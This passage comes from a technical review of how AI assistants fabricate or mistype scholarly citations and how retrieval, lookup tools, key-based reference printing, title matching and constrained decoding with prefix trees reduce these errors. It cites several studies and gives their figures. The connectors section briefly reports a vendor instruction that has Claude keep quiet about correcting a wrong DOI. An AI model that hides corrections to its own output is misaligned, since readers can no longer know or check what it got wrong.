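Even after a successful search, the model can cite a record for something the record does not contain. In the OpenAlex example, it might read only the title and cite the 2018 paper for a percentage it learned in training. To prevent this, Munin requires its reading tool to quote the exact sentence that supports each answer, which makes the error easier to spot but doesn't rule it out. In about 9% of the answers it gave, the tool quoted a real sentence but misinterpreted it.

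Munin also checks each finished answer for papers that appear in none of the tool results. If it finds one, it attaches a warning but leaves the citation in place, so this check alone does not guarantee that every cited paper exists.

### Web addresses from assistants that can search

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) is the largest test of citations from commercial assistants with search. It tests web addresses, not bibliographic records, in answers from ten systems to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight were models with web search, and the other two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

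The researchers requested each URL in the answers. If a URL returned an error or no response, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They labeled it *stale* if the archive had a copy, because the page must once have existed, and *hallucinated* if there was no copy.

| System | Addresses | Did not open | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
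| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

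These counts total 23,269 addresses, although the abstract gives 53,090. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may do better.

The researchers conclude that deep research agents hallucinate web addresses more often than the other eight systems (10.7% against 4.8%), but this difference comes entirely from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search. The researchers suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not confirm this from outside. The four GPT models had no stale addresses. Real search results usually include some pages that have since disappeared, so these models may have written some addresses from memory.

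The definition of a hallucinated address wrongly includes real pages that the archive never saved. It can also miss an invented address if the website blocks automated visitors, because the researchers did not count "access forbidden" responses as failures. This matters for scholarly sources because most of these responses came from academic publishers. The researchers opened 383 addresses that had returned this response in a real browser and judged 99.7% to be working. But most showed only a paywall or a blocking page, which proves that the publisher's site works but not that the article exists.

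A bad web address is also different from a fabricated citation. A reference to a real paper can have a broken link, and an invented reference can have a working link to a journal's home page. The rates in the table are therefore not comparable with the rates of fabricated references that Topaz and colleagues measured.

The study also includes 168,021 addresses from three newer models that answered experts' questions in 32 fields. Of these, 8.2% did not open. This figure mostly reflects dead links in the search results rather than addresses the models invented, because the researchers took the addresses from the data that the search tools returned and not from the text of the answers.

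In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the three models 435 of the same questions and gave them a tool that classifies web addresses as working, stale, probably hallucinated or unknown. The models could check their addresses and replace bad ones over several rounds. The share of addresses that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

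The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because the tool could not determine the status of 10% to 20% of the addresses. When the researchers checked a sample of unknown addresses from the earlier run, 11% were dead. At that rate, the unknown addresses would add about two percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude, and one for Gemini.

The benefit also depends on how the model responds to the tool. In a preliminary test with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the addresses in the final answers still did not work. The model called the checker but then proposed the same bad addresses again, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds. Software that deleted the flagged addresses would avoid this problem.

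### Scholarly connectors in current assistants

Several commercial assistants now offer connectors, which are ready-made tools for searching outside services. Many use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 and that OpenAI and Google now support. A search service that follows the standard can connect to many assistants without separate code for each.

The PubMed connector lets Claude search for articles, retrieve their details and abstracts, and match a reference to its PubMed ID. Anthropic says PubMed has more than 36 million records and that Claude can read the full text of about 8 million of them. For most of the others, it can read no more than the abstract.

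Claude can also search articles from the publisher Wiley. Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude* describes a service that returns passages from more than three million articles, with DOI links. The service covers only Wiley's content during its beta. Wiley also offers its content through Mistral's Le Chat and Perplexity, according to a news release in Price's *Wiley Announces Launch of AI Gateway* (2025).

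OpenAlex has connectors for both Claude and ChatGPT. By default, they use a model to reorder the top 100 results by each work's title, venue, year and type, but not its abstract, so a relevant paper with an uninformative title might rank low. Scite's connector covers more than 250 million articles, according to Knowledgespeak. It also shows whether citing papers support a claim, contrast with it or only mention it.

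These connectors supply records and passages, but the providers describe no mechanism to stop the assistant from citing other works. For example, Anthropic promises "verifiable citations and DOI links" on its Scholar Gateway page. Readers can check these citations, but Claude could still add a reference from memory to the same answer.

Some connectors also check references. LibKey, from the library software company Third Iron, links references to articles that a library's users can read. Third Iron's *Claude Enterprise and LibKey MCP (Beta)* says that the LibKey connector also detects hallucinated identifiers and prompts Claude to look again. Third Iron tells administrators to add a standing instruction for Claude to load the connector and look up every article in a bibliography. Without it, users must ask for the lookup themselves. Either way, the check depends on Claude following an instruction.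 The standing instruction also tells Claude not to mention its attempts to correct a DOI, so the reader may never learn that the first one was wrong.

Anthropic's page *Scholar Sidekick* (2026) describes a connector that turns identifiers into formatted references and can check for retractions and signs of fabrication. The connector can check only the references the model gives it.

A developer can add the missing restriction by connecting to PubMed through Anthropic's API instead of the Claude app. The developer's software then receives both the search results and the answer, and can reject any citation not in those results.

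## Producing the printed reference from the record

Even when a search returns the right record, the printed reference can be wrong, because the model often types it itself. It may shorten the author list, give the preprint's year instead of the article's, or change a digit in the DOI. In an experiment reported in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026), a model with web search changed the author name "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". The cited work exists, so the existence guarantee still holds even though the reference is wrong.

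### A key in place of the reference

To close this gap, a developer can stop the model from typing references at all. The design has four steps:

1. Where a citation belongs, the model writes only a key, which is a short string that identifies one record, such as its OpenAlex number.
2. Software checks the key against the records that searches have returned during the session.
3. If the key is among them, software writes the reference from the record.
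4. If it is not, software refuses the key, and the model has to choose another one or leave the claim uncited.

In pseudocode:

```
session = {}                         # no records yet

for each record r that a search returns:
    session[r.id] = r

for each key k in the draft:
    if k is in session:
        replace k with format(session[k])
    else:
        refuse k; ask the model for another key or none
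```

Suppose the session contains the 2018 paper on open access from the OpenAlex example above, and the model writes:

```
One study measured how much of the literature is free to read
{cite: W2741809807}.
```

Software finds the record W2741809807 in the session and prints its title, "The state of OA: a large-scale analysis of the prevalence and impact of Open Access articles", along with its authors, journal, year (2018) and DOI (10.7717/peerj.4375), so the model doesn't write any of these details.

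Now suppose the model swaps the last two digits and writes W2741809870. No search returned that number, so software refuses it, even if OpenAlex has a work with that number. A check against the whole index would be weaker. If the mistyped number belonged to a paper on beetles, the reader would get a perfectly formatted reference to a paper on beetles. (Constrained decoding would stop the model from writing the wrong number in the first place.)

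The printed reference is always f(r_k), where r_k is the record with key k and f is the formatting code, so a wrong detail can come only from the record or from a bug in f. But the model still chooses k, so it can attach a valid key to a claim that the record does not support.

### Typed and exported references compared

Szeider built MCP-DBLP, which closely resembles this design. It connects an assistant to DBLP, an index of more than six million computer-science publications. The model searches DBLP and passes the key of the paper it selects to a tool. The tool fetches the entry from DBLP in BibTeX, a plain-text format that stores each detail of a reference in a labelled field. Another tool later writes all the entries to a file and returns only the file's location to the model. Many other scholarly connectors return the formatted reference to the model, which could then alter it while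 copying.

If DBLP has no entry for a key, the tool reports an error. But it accepts any key in DBLP, not only those from the current session, so a mistyped key that belongs to another paper would get through. Szeider reduces this risk by having the model add each paper right after finding it, while the key is still recent in its context.

He tested the system on 104 papers from DBLP, describing each one vaguely, for example as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to produce the BibTeX entries without help from a user. The table gives averages over three runs.

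| Outcome | Web search, model types the entry | DBLP search, model types the entry | DBLP search, software writes the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Author list cut short | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| No entry | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The last two columns use the same search, so comparing them shows the effect of typing. When the model typed the entries from DBLP's search results, it left out DOIs, volumes or page numbers in more than a third of them but got no details wrong. The zeros in the last column are less informative than they look because the correct answers also came from DBLP, so an exported entry for the right paper was almost certain to match.

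The wrong-paper rate is more useful, and exporting did not lower it. About one entry in six was an error-free reference to a paper other than the one requested. Szeider blames the vague descriptions, some of which fit several papers, and expects that a user who could answer questions would prevent many of these errors.

### How accurate typed references are when models can search

In a larger study with clearer requests, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for BibTeX entries for 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each request gave the paper's title and its first author, or both authors if there were two. Each model had its developer's web search, and the models used it for 97.4% of the entries overall.

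The researchers scored nine fields per entry and accepted the details of any citable version of the paper, such as the preprint or the journal article. Of 23,103 fields, 83.6% were correct, but only 50.9% of the 2,793 entries were correct in every field. That share was 46.1% for GPT-5, 53.0% for Claude and 53.6% for Gemini.

Most of the errors were omissions. Models left out 10.1% of the fields, got 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from another paper. The first author and publication type were correct most often, at 91.1% each. DOIs were correct 75.5% of the time and issue numbers 72.0%.

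One scoring choice raises the whole-entry figure and another lowers it. The authors field counted as correct if the first author's surname matched, and the request had supplied that name. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy for this field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. The request also included the title, but only 80.6% of titles counted as correct, mostly because of small differences in wording or formatting that a reader might not mind.

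Accuracy depended most on how well known the paper was. Models filled in 92.7% of fields correctly for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, 82.0% for little-cited papers, and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. For the newest group, only 41.4% of page numbers were correct. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory. The results are consistent with this, but the researchers could not observe whether a model copied a detail or remembered it. Accuracy may also be lower for new papers because web pages about them contain fewer details.

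Two of their examples show how different the errors can be. Gemini found the right paper on social circles in networks but gave its pages as 539–547, while the reference data list 548–556. GPT-5, asked for a paper on where cancer returns after kidney surgery, returned a complete entry for a different paper on the same disease, with the same first author and year. Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 895 had one or two wrong fields, and only 14 had three or more fields from another paper. Software could therefore correct most of these entries by filling in the details from the right record.

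### Adding a lookup tool

Rao and Callison-Burch built such a tool, called clibib. Given a DOI, a PubMed number or another identifier, it looks up the matching record through a server from the reference manager Zotero and returns it in BibTeX, without using a language model. The server draws on Crossref, DBLP, PubMed and other databases. The tool also accepts a title, but this is less reliable because it must choose the closest of several candidates.

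They added clibib in two ways. In the single-stage version, the model could call clibib while searching the web and then wrote the entry. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote an entry using web search alone. Software then looked up the record and gave the model both, with instructions to replace its own values with the record's if the titles matched. The table gives the percentage of correct fields.

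| Model | Web search only | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | not tested | 94.9 |

With the single-stage version, 69.2% of GPT-5's entries had no errors, up from 46.1% with web search only, and Claude's share rose to 70.4% from 53.0%. Gemini could not be tested with it because Google's service did not allow its search and an outside tool in the same request. The two-stage version raised the share from 50.9% to 78.3% across all three models. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the single-stage version.

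The researchers attribute the difference to separating the search from the revision, which gives the model one task at a time. That may be part of the reason, but according to the published algorithm, the two-stage version also used software to take the URL or DOI for the lookup from the paper's own metadata. In the single-stage version, the model had to find the identifier itself and could look up the wrong paper. A system that keeps the records from its searches would have the same advantage as the two-stage version, because it already has the identifier.

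The gains may also be somewhat overstated because the researchers used clibib to build much of the reference data. To check, they measured the gain in only the three fields where they had compared the data with DBLP or PubMed, and found that it was even larger. But DBLP contained only 22 of the 250 quantum-computing papers they looked up, so much of that subset had no independent check.

In both versions, the model still wrote the final entry, and some of the remaining errors occurred because the models sometimes left out fields during the revision. Others occurred because records were missing. In the single-stage version, 11.1% of all lookups found nothing, as did 18.2% of lookups for AI papers, many of which appear only at workshops or as preprints. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test printing the record as it is, which is the simplest option.

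### Tagged references in Munin

The research assistant Munin applies a related check earlier, when the model asks to read a paper. Each request carries a tag showing whether the model named the paper by DOI, arXiv number, internal number, web address or title. The tag lets Munin flag DOIs as possibly invented. Fischer and colleagues point out that Munin also logs the flagged DOIs, so developers can count them.

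Munin performs the second of the four steps but omits the refusal in the fourth. It records the suspicious DOI but doesn't block it, and the model still writes the references in its answer. The software that looks up identifiers does not use a language model, so it cannot invent a record. When a record lacks its authors, the software marks them as unknown, because a model might otherwise guess them.

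Munin comes closer to the full design when it extracts data from papers. The reading tool stores the extracted table and gives the main model only a pointer to it and five sample rows. The model can describe the table or pass it on, but it cannot mistype the values in the other rows because it never receives them.

Software that prints references from records will reproduce the records' mistakes, which can be common. Munin's program for reading uploaded PDFs sometimes picks up a DOI from the reference list instead of the paper's own, which can merge the details of two papers into one record. To catch this, Munin compares the title in the PDF with the title registered for the DOI. An audit of Munin's user-uploaded papers flagged 22.4% of the titles as wrong, although 30% to 40% of the flags were mistaken. A large public index should have fewer errors of this kind than a collection built from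 PDFs, but it will still have some. Fischer and colleagues stopped using one major scholarly service to repair author lists after it returned the wrong authors for 3 of 16 test records.

### Matching a draft reference to the nearest record

A system can also let the model draft a complete reference and then replace it with the closest record in the index. This works with models that don't use keys, and with old bibliographies that a user wants to clean up. The difficulty is deciding how closely a reference must match a record before the system replaces it.

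CiteAnchor, the checker by Tong and colleagues, compares titles by their words. If A and B are the sets of words in the two titles,

overlap = |A ∩ B| / max(|A|, |B|)

One reference in their data cites "Industry 4.0, smart manufacturing, and industrial engineering: Challenges and opportunities". The record has the same authors and year, but its title lacks the part after the colon. If "4.0" counts as two words, the titles share eight of the longer one's ten distinct words, an overlap of 0.8. A system that required an overlap of 0.9 would reject this reference even though the work is real.

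A model might also invent the title "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" when the index contains a paper called "Watermarking source code with neural networks". Three of the six words in the invented title match, so the overlap is 0.5. A system that required an overlap of only 0.4 would replace the invented reference with this real paper, which the model may never have seen and which may not support the claim.

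A threshold of 0.6 would handle both cases correctly but fail on others. The paper by Kenny and Keane that Xu and colleagues had to find by hand has a far longer title than the one in the reference, so the overlap would be low even though it is the right paper. No single title threshold works for all three cases.

CiteAnchor therefore also uses other evidence. A record's title must overlap substantially with the reference, and either the title or the authors must clearly match. The record must also describe the work itself, since some records exist only because other papers cite the work. If exactly one work qualifies, software builds the corrected reference from the retrieved records. Otherwise, CiteAnchor proposes nothing.

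Tong and colleagues tested this on their 423 faulty references, 252 of which can be traced to a single real work. They did not try a range of thresholds, but they compared CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna and OpenResearcher, an open-weight model trained for web research. Both models searched the web and made their own decisions.

| Result | CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | CiteAnchor with OpenResearcher | OpenResearcher with web search |
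|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed a source for a traceable reference | 65.9% | 85.3% | 68.7% | 61.9% |
| Share of those proposals that were correct | 95.2% | 90.2% | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Rejected an untraceable reference without proposing a source | 92.4% | 31.0% | 86.0% | 3.5% |
| Right outcome over all 423 | 74.7% | 58.4% | 70.7% | 5.4% |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the stricter method proposed fewer sources but was much better at proposing none when there was no source to find. OpenResearcher, searching on its own, wrongly proposed a source for 120 of the 171 references that had no identifiable one.

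OpenResearcher's other errors again show the problem with having the model type the reference itself. It proposed 156 sources for the traceable references, and 129 were the right work. But in 70 of those, it repeated the author list from the faulty reference, which was usually the part that needed correcting. CiteAnchor takes the authors from the record, which helps explain why the same model did much better in CiteAnchor.

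These results may understate how often matching would work in a writing assistant. CiteAnchor first checks whether a reference is wrong, and it fails the test if it accepts a faulty one. A writing assistant could skip that check and always print the matching record. But the test includes only the reference, not the sentence that cites it, so it cannot show whether the recovered paper supports the claim.

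Software that looks up a record by the identifier in the draft can print a correct reference to the wrong paper. Of the 171 untraceable references, 39 had an arXiv number, and 35 of those numbers belonged to real papers, none of which had the cited title. One reference, to a supposed survey on deploying language models, had the number of a paper that compares search engines with chatbots.

The safest response to an uncertain match is to ask which paper is meant. When a title fits several papers, Munin's reading tool returns all the candidates, and its rules forbid picking the first one automatically. A model can still offer a real paper when someone asks about an invented one. In the test with 100 non-existent papers, 13 of Qwen3.8's refusals also cited a real paper from the collection. Fischer and colleagues read only four of these by hand, so it is unclear how often the model presented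 the paper as the answer rather than as related reading. Their automatic scoring counted all 13 as correct refusals.

### Works that the text names without a key

All of these checks start from a key or a reference, so they miss a work that the model names only in a sentence, such as "Smith and colleagues showed that the effect disappears in larger samples".

Munin has a partial check for this. After each answer, software looks for phrases of the form "Smith et al." and flags any whose surname appears in none of the tool results from that turn. It compares whole words, so "Li" does not match "Lipid". But a common surname is likely to appear in the results by chance. The published description also covers only the "et al." form, so the check might miss "Smith and colleagues".

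A stricter system could also apply the four steps to names in the text. The model would write a key with an instruction to print the authors' names, and software would fill them in from the record. A second check would reject any other surname next to a verb such as "showed" or "found". That check would also reject some harmless sentences, such as one about the history of a method, and it would still miss "a well-known Danish trial found", which refers to a study without naming anyone.

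## Blocking every token that does not continue an indexed title or identifier

Constrained decoding blocks every token that does not continue an indexed key, so the model cannot write a key that is missing from the index. A system that checks keys after the model has written them must instead reject the invalid ones and prompt the model again.

### The algorithm

The permitted strings can be titles, DOIs or index numbers. Before anyone uses the system, software splits each string into tokens, adds an end marker, and stores the result in a prefix tree, or trie. Each path spells one string, and strings that start with the same tokens share the first part of their path. The end of each path points to a record.

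```
# once, for the whole index
for each record r:
    add the path tokens(r.title) + (end) to the tree
    store r at the end of the path

# each time the model cites
node = root
repeat:
    p = the model's probabilities for the next token
    for each token t that is not a child of node:
        p[t] = 0
    rescale p so that it adds up to 1
    t = choose a token using p
    if t is (end): return the stored record
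    node = the child of node for t
```

If A is the set of tokens that the tree allows next, the new probability of a token is

P_c(x_t | x_<t) = P(x_t | x_<t) · 1[x_t ∈ A] / Z

The term 1[x_t ∈ A] is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Z is the sum of the allowed tokens' original probabilities, and dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The shape of the tree guarantees that cited works exist, even if the model chooses tokens at random. Every node before an end marker has at least one child, so the model always has a token to write, and it can stop only at an end marker, where there is a record. The only exception is when a length limit cuts off a title partway through, which software can detect.

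### A citation traced through four titles

Suppose an index contains four works, called "Open access", "Open access citations", "Open peer review" and "Citation counts". If each word is one token, the tree looks like this:

```
root
├── Open
│   ├── access
│   │   ├── (end)          → record 1
│   │   └── citations
│   │       └── (end)      → record 2
│   └── peer
│       └── review
│           └── (end)      → record 3
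└── Citation
    └── counts
        └── (end)          → record 4
```

The model has just written that free papers attract more citations, and it now starts a citation. At each step, software picks the most probable allowed token. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Title so far | Some of the model's probabilities | Allowed by the tree | After zeroing and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
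| (nothing) | The 0.40, Open 0.30, Citation 0.10 | Open, Citation | Open 0.75, Citation 0.25 |
| Open | access 0.60, data 0.20, peer 0.02 | access, peer | access 0.97, peer 0.03 |
| Open access | increases 0.50, citations 0.20, (end) 0.05 | citations, (end) | citations 0.80, (end) 0.20 |
| Open access citations | in 0.40, (end) 0.30 | (end) | (end) 1.00 |

The model cites record 2. At three of the four steps, its most probable token was not in the tree, so without the restriction it would have written a different title, perhaps one that does not exist.

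Picking one token at a time is risky, because a model that has written "Open" can't go back if none of the titles under it fit. Most systems therefore use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial titles. With two beams, the system above would keep both "Open access" and "Citation counts" and compare the complete titles. Beam search reduces the risk but doesn't remove the bias from zeroing tokens one step at a time.

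The tree has no path that lets the model decline to cite a source. A developer can add one, such as "no suitable source", which the model can then generate like any title.

### Switching the restriction on and off

Most of an answer is free prose, so the restriction must apply only inside citations. The developer has the model write an opening marker wherever a citation belongs. When software detects this marker, it goes to the root of the tree and blocks tokens until the model writes the end marker. The model then continues its sentence without the restriction.

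The model has to learn when to write the opening marker, either from training or from examples in the prompt. If it writes a reference as ordinary prose, without the marker, the tree does not restrict its tokens.

The end marker is also necessary because one title can be the start of another. After "Open access", the model may have finished the title or may be about to add "citations". Without an end marker, software could not distinguish the two cases, and if it always stopped at the first complete title, the model could never cite record 2.

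### Duplicate titles, subtitles and different ways to split a word

Each string must identify exactly one record. Journals publish many pieces called "Editorial", and these all share one path in a tree of titles, so software cannot tell which one the model is citing. A developer can add the year or first author to such titles, much as Wikipedia adds a description in parentheses to distinguish articles with the same name. The developer can instead use identifiers, which are already unique, but models learn arbitrary numbers less well than meaningful names.

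The tree corrects some errors in subtitles. In the example from Tong and colleagues, a reference added "Challenges and opportunities" to a title that has no subtitle in the record. A tree that contained the record would have forced the model to stop at the end of the real title, unless a longer title in the tree began with the same words. If a model would otherwise stop at "The state of OA", the tree also makes it add the rest of the 2018 paper's title.

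Differences earlier in a title are more dangerous. If the model writes "The state of" and then gives most of its probability to "open" instead of "OA", the tree will either block "open" or lead the model to another paper whose title starts with "The state of open". Permitting several strings for the same record would help. mGENRE, a multilingual system that matches names in a text to encyclopedia entries, does something similar. According to *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024), it gives each entry several permitted names, one per language, and considers all of them when scoring the entry.

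The same title can also be split into tokens in different ways. A model could write "medical" as one token or as "med" followed by "ical". A tree of tokens usually stores only one of these and blocks the other. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, avoid this by building the tree from characters, so that it accepts any sequence of tokens that spells a permitted string. In practice the difference may be small. They compared the two kinds of tree on 100 requests at each of four list sizes, from 500 to 5,000 strings, and the model wrote the same tokens with both trees every time. However, those strings were made-up names of software tools, and scholarly titles contain more unusual words.

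### GENRE and encyclopedia titles

The method goes back to GENRE, which De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) presented in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*. Earlier systems found the right Wikipedia article by comparing embeddings. GENRE writes the article's title one token at a time, using a tree of about six million titles. De Cao and colleagues trained BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters, to read a passage with one name marked and write the title of the matching article. They used beam search and set the probabilities of blocked tokens to zero without rescaling the rest, because this worked better in their tests.

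The restriction improved accuracy, but most of GENRE's ability came from training. Across six sets of test passages, GENRE had an average F1 of 85.1 when it could write any Wikipedia title but no other text, and 79.6 when its output was unrestricted.

GENRE's accuracy also depended heavily on how closely the marked name in the passage matched the title. In a separate test, it was 96.6% when the two were identical, 86.9% when they partly matched, and 59.9% when they had nothing in common. A sentence that cites a paper rarely contains the paper's title, so scholarly citations are probably most like the last group.

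An index gains new papers every day, and GENRE can add an entry to its tree without further training, because the tree needs only the entry's name. De Cao and colleagues tested this with 50 articles from 2020, which were newer than the training data. GENRE identified all 19 articles whose titles appeared word for word in the passage, and 14 of the other 31.

A second version of GENRE switches the restriction on and off within a text. Given "In 1503, Leonardo began painting the Mona Lisa", it copies the sentence, marking "Leonardo" as a name and using the tree to write the title "Leonardo da Vinci" after it. It can annotate only existing text, because outside the titles it can only copy the next word or mark a name.

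### RICHES and passages in running text

RICHES, a system from Google DeepMind, extended the idea to text that the model composes itself. In *From RAG to RICHES*, Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024) prompted the language model PaLM 2 with three worked examples and did no extra training. The model writes a few unconstrained keywords about what it needs to find, then an opening marker, then a statement that must appear word for word in a collection of texts. It can repeat this several times before answering. For a question about when the Marathon chocolate bar changed its name to Snickers, it retrieved the statement "Marathon was renamed Snickers in 1990".

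To allow any stretch of text in a collection, a prefix tree would need a path starting from every word, which would make it enormous. RICHES uses an FM-index instead, a compressed structure for finding any substring of a text. It is based on a sorted list of all the text's endings. For the text "open access papers and open data", the list is:

```
1  access papers and open data
2  and open data
3  data
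4  open access papers and open data
5  open data
6  papers and open data
```

Sorting puts all endings that start with the same words next to each other. If the model has written "open", software looks at lines 4 and 5 and finds that the next word must be "access" or "data". If the model then writes "data", only line 5 still matches. The FM-index stores this information without writing out the full list. The time needed to find the allowed tokens depends on the size of the model's vocabulary but not on the size of the collection.

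Jain and colleagues tried restricting the model to several kinds of text, all from Wikipedia. The first result was right for 33.9% of questions when the model had to write a short, self-contained statement of fact, compared with 20.6% for ordinary sentences and 19.5% for titles. When asked who holds the most world records, the version restricted to sentences produced "As of January 2021, he has 1.7 million followers on Twitter", which is in the collection but doesn't answer the question.

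The better results came with a weaker guarantee. Another language model had written the 256 million short statements in the index by breaking up Wikipedia passages, so an indexed statement might not quite match the original article.

The table compares RICHES with the same PaLM 2 model answering without retrieval and with a system that searches repeatedly. Each has two scores out of 100. The first measures how closely the answer's words match the correct answer, and the second is a checking model's rating of how well the retrieved text supports the answer.

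| System | Questions that need one source | Questions that need two sources |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 41.4 / not measured | 39.1 / not measured |
| Repeated search | 34.4 / 66.8 | 34.2 / 30.9 |
| RICHES | 40.2 / 59.2 | 41.0 / 36.5 |

RICHES answered about as well as the model did from memory, so its main benefit was the evidence it provided. That evidence was worse than the search system's for simple questions and somewhat better for harder ones. Jain and colleagues claim a 15-point improvement in answers to the harder questions, but that appears to rely on a larger version of PaLM 2. With the same model, the improvement was 6.8 points.

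Beam search was essential to RICHES. Its answer score on the simple questions was 19.3 with one beam and 40.2 with ten. In free text, the extra beams filled up with slight rewordings of the same keywords, so RICHES uses all ten beams inside the restricted stretches and one outside them.

Of 50 failures on the harder questions, 26 occurred because the model did not write the right statement even though the index contained it, and 20 because the index lacked a usable statement. A system restricted to scholarly papers might fail more often, since PaLM 2 was trained on Wikipedia many times over and would reproduce most papers less reliably.

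### Memory and speed with millions of titles

GENRE's tree of six million Wikipedia titles has about 17 million internal nodes and takes up 600 MB, or about 100 bytes per title. De Cao and colleagues estimate that embeddings for the same articles would need 24 GB. At 100 bytes per title, a tree for the more than 300 million works in OpenAlex's core would take up about 30 GB. It would probably be larger, because Wikipedia titles average only six tokens and most paper titles are longer.

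Each lookup in a tree takes little computation, and beam search does not have to score every title, so its running time depends on the number of beams and the length of the title, not on the number of titles in the index. But language models run on accelerators, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are badly suited to trees. These chips are fastest when they read long, continuous blocks of memory and do the same operation on many numbers at once, while the nodes of a tree are scattered through memory and have different numbers of children. If the tree is stored in the computer's main memory instead of on the accelerator, the accelerator has to stop at every token and wait for the main processor to send the list of allowed tokens.

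Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, solve this with a system called STATIC, which YouTube uses to recommend videos. They number the nodes and store all the tree's branches in one long list, sorted by the node they start from. A second list records where each node's branches begin. The four-title tree would become:

```
node:         0 root   1 Open   2 Citation   3 Open access   ...
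starts at:    0        2        4            5               ...

position:     0      1          2        3      4        5       6           ...
token:        Open   Citation   access   peer   counts   (end)   citations   ...
```

The branches of node 3, "Open access", start at position 5, and the next node's start at position 7. Software therefore reads positions 5 and 6 to find what can follow "Open access", which is either the end marker or "citations". STATIC always reads enough positions for the node with the most branches at that level, then ignores the extra ones. All beams can then go through the same steps at the same time, entirely on the accelerator.

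Su and colleagues tested STATIC on TPU v6e chips with a three-billion-parameter model restricted to recommending from a set of 20 million recent videos. The restriction added 0.033 milliseconds per token, which increased the model's running time by 0.25%. An ordinary tree on the main processor added 31.3 milliseconds, 948 times as much. With 100 million randomly generated items, STATIC added 0.039 milliseconds, while the ordinary tree ran out of memory. The 948-fold difference may be partly due to the ordinary tree being built from Python dictionaries, which are slow. A tree in a faster language might have done better, although it would still have had to exchange data with the TPU at every token.

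STATIC may be slower with titles. It represents each video by eight codes from a set of 2,048, and its table of every possible pair of codes for the first two positions takes about 17 MB. The language model Qwen3-8B has about 151,000 tokens, so the same table would take about 94 GB. Without the table, STATIC slows down as the number of possible next tokens grows, and thousands of words can follow "The" at the start of a title. Giving each paper a short code would avoid this, but the model would have to learn the codes. STATIC also builds its lists in advance and cannot yet update them as new items arrive, which is inconvenient for an index that grows daily.

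General-purpose tools for constrained decoding accept many kinds of rules and can be slow to process a long list of strings. Xu and Bouyarmane proposed trie automata in August 2026 to address this problem. Their software builds a tree of characters and works out in advance which tokens can follow at each node. For the strings "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records", for example, it might allow only "medical" at the root and then "_bill", "_cod" or "_rec". The software needs only one pass through the tree because its algorithm searches for all of the vocabulary's tokens at once.

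The new method took 40 to 52 milliseconds across tests to prepare 10,000 strings with Qwen3-8B on a server with A100 GPUs. A tree of tokens like GENRE's took 369 milliseconds, but was faster for lists of fewer than about 1,000 strings. The largest set, with 100,000 strings, took 67 milliseconds to prepare and 8 MB to store. Finding the allowed tokens then took 0.65 microseconds per step, compared with about 6 for XGrammar, a widely used general-purpose tool. This difference hardly matters for a single user, because applying the result to the whole vocabulary takes another 31 microseconds with either method. With 256 simultaneous requests, the new method completed 219 requests per second and XGrammar completed 7.5, but much of that difference comes from how the serving program, vLLM, handles the two methods.

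These tests involved far fewer strings than a large bibliographic index contains, and most of the strings were short. They also show that a valid output can still be wrong. When Xu and Bouyarmane restricted a model to the 74,719 codes in a US classification of diseases, its accuracy was 0%. It was also 0% when the model wrote freely and software matched its answer to the nearest code, so the restriction was not the cause.

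### Who can block tokens

Constrained decoding requires the ability to change the probability of every token at each step. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can do this. The serving program vLLM, for example, accepts a small piece of code that edits the probabilities before each token is chosen. Users of a hosted model generally send a prompt and receive finished text, so they cannot apply their own tree.

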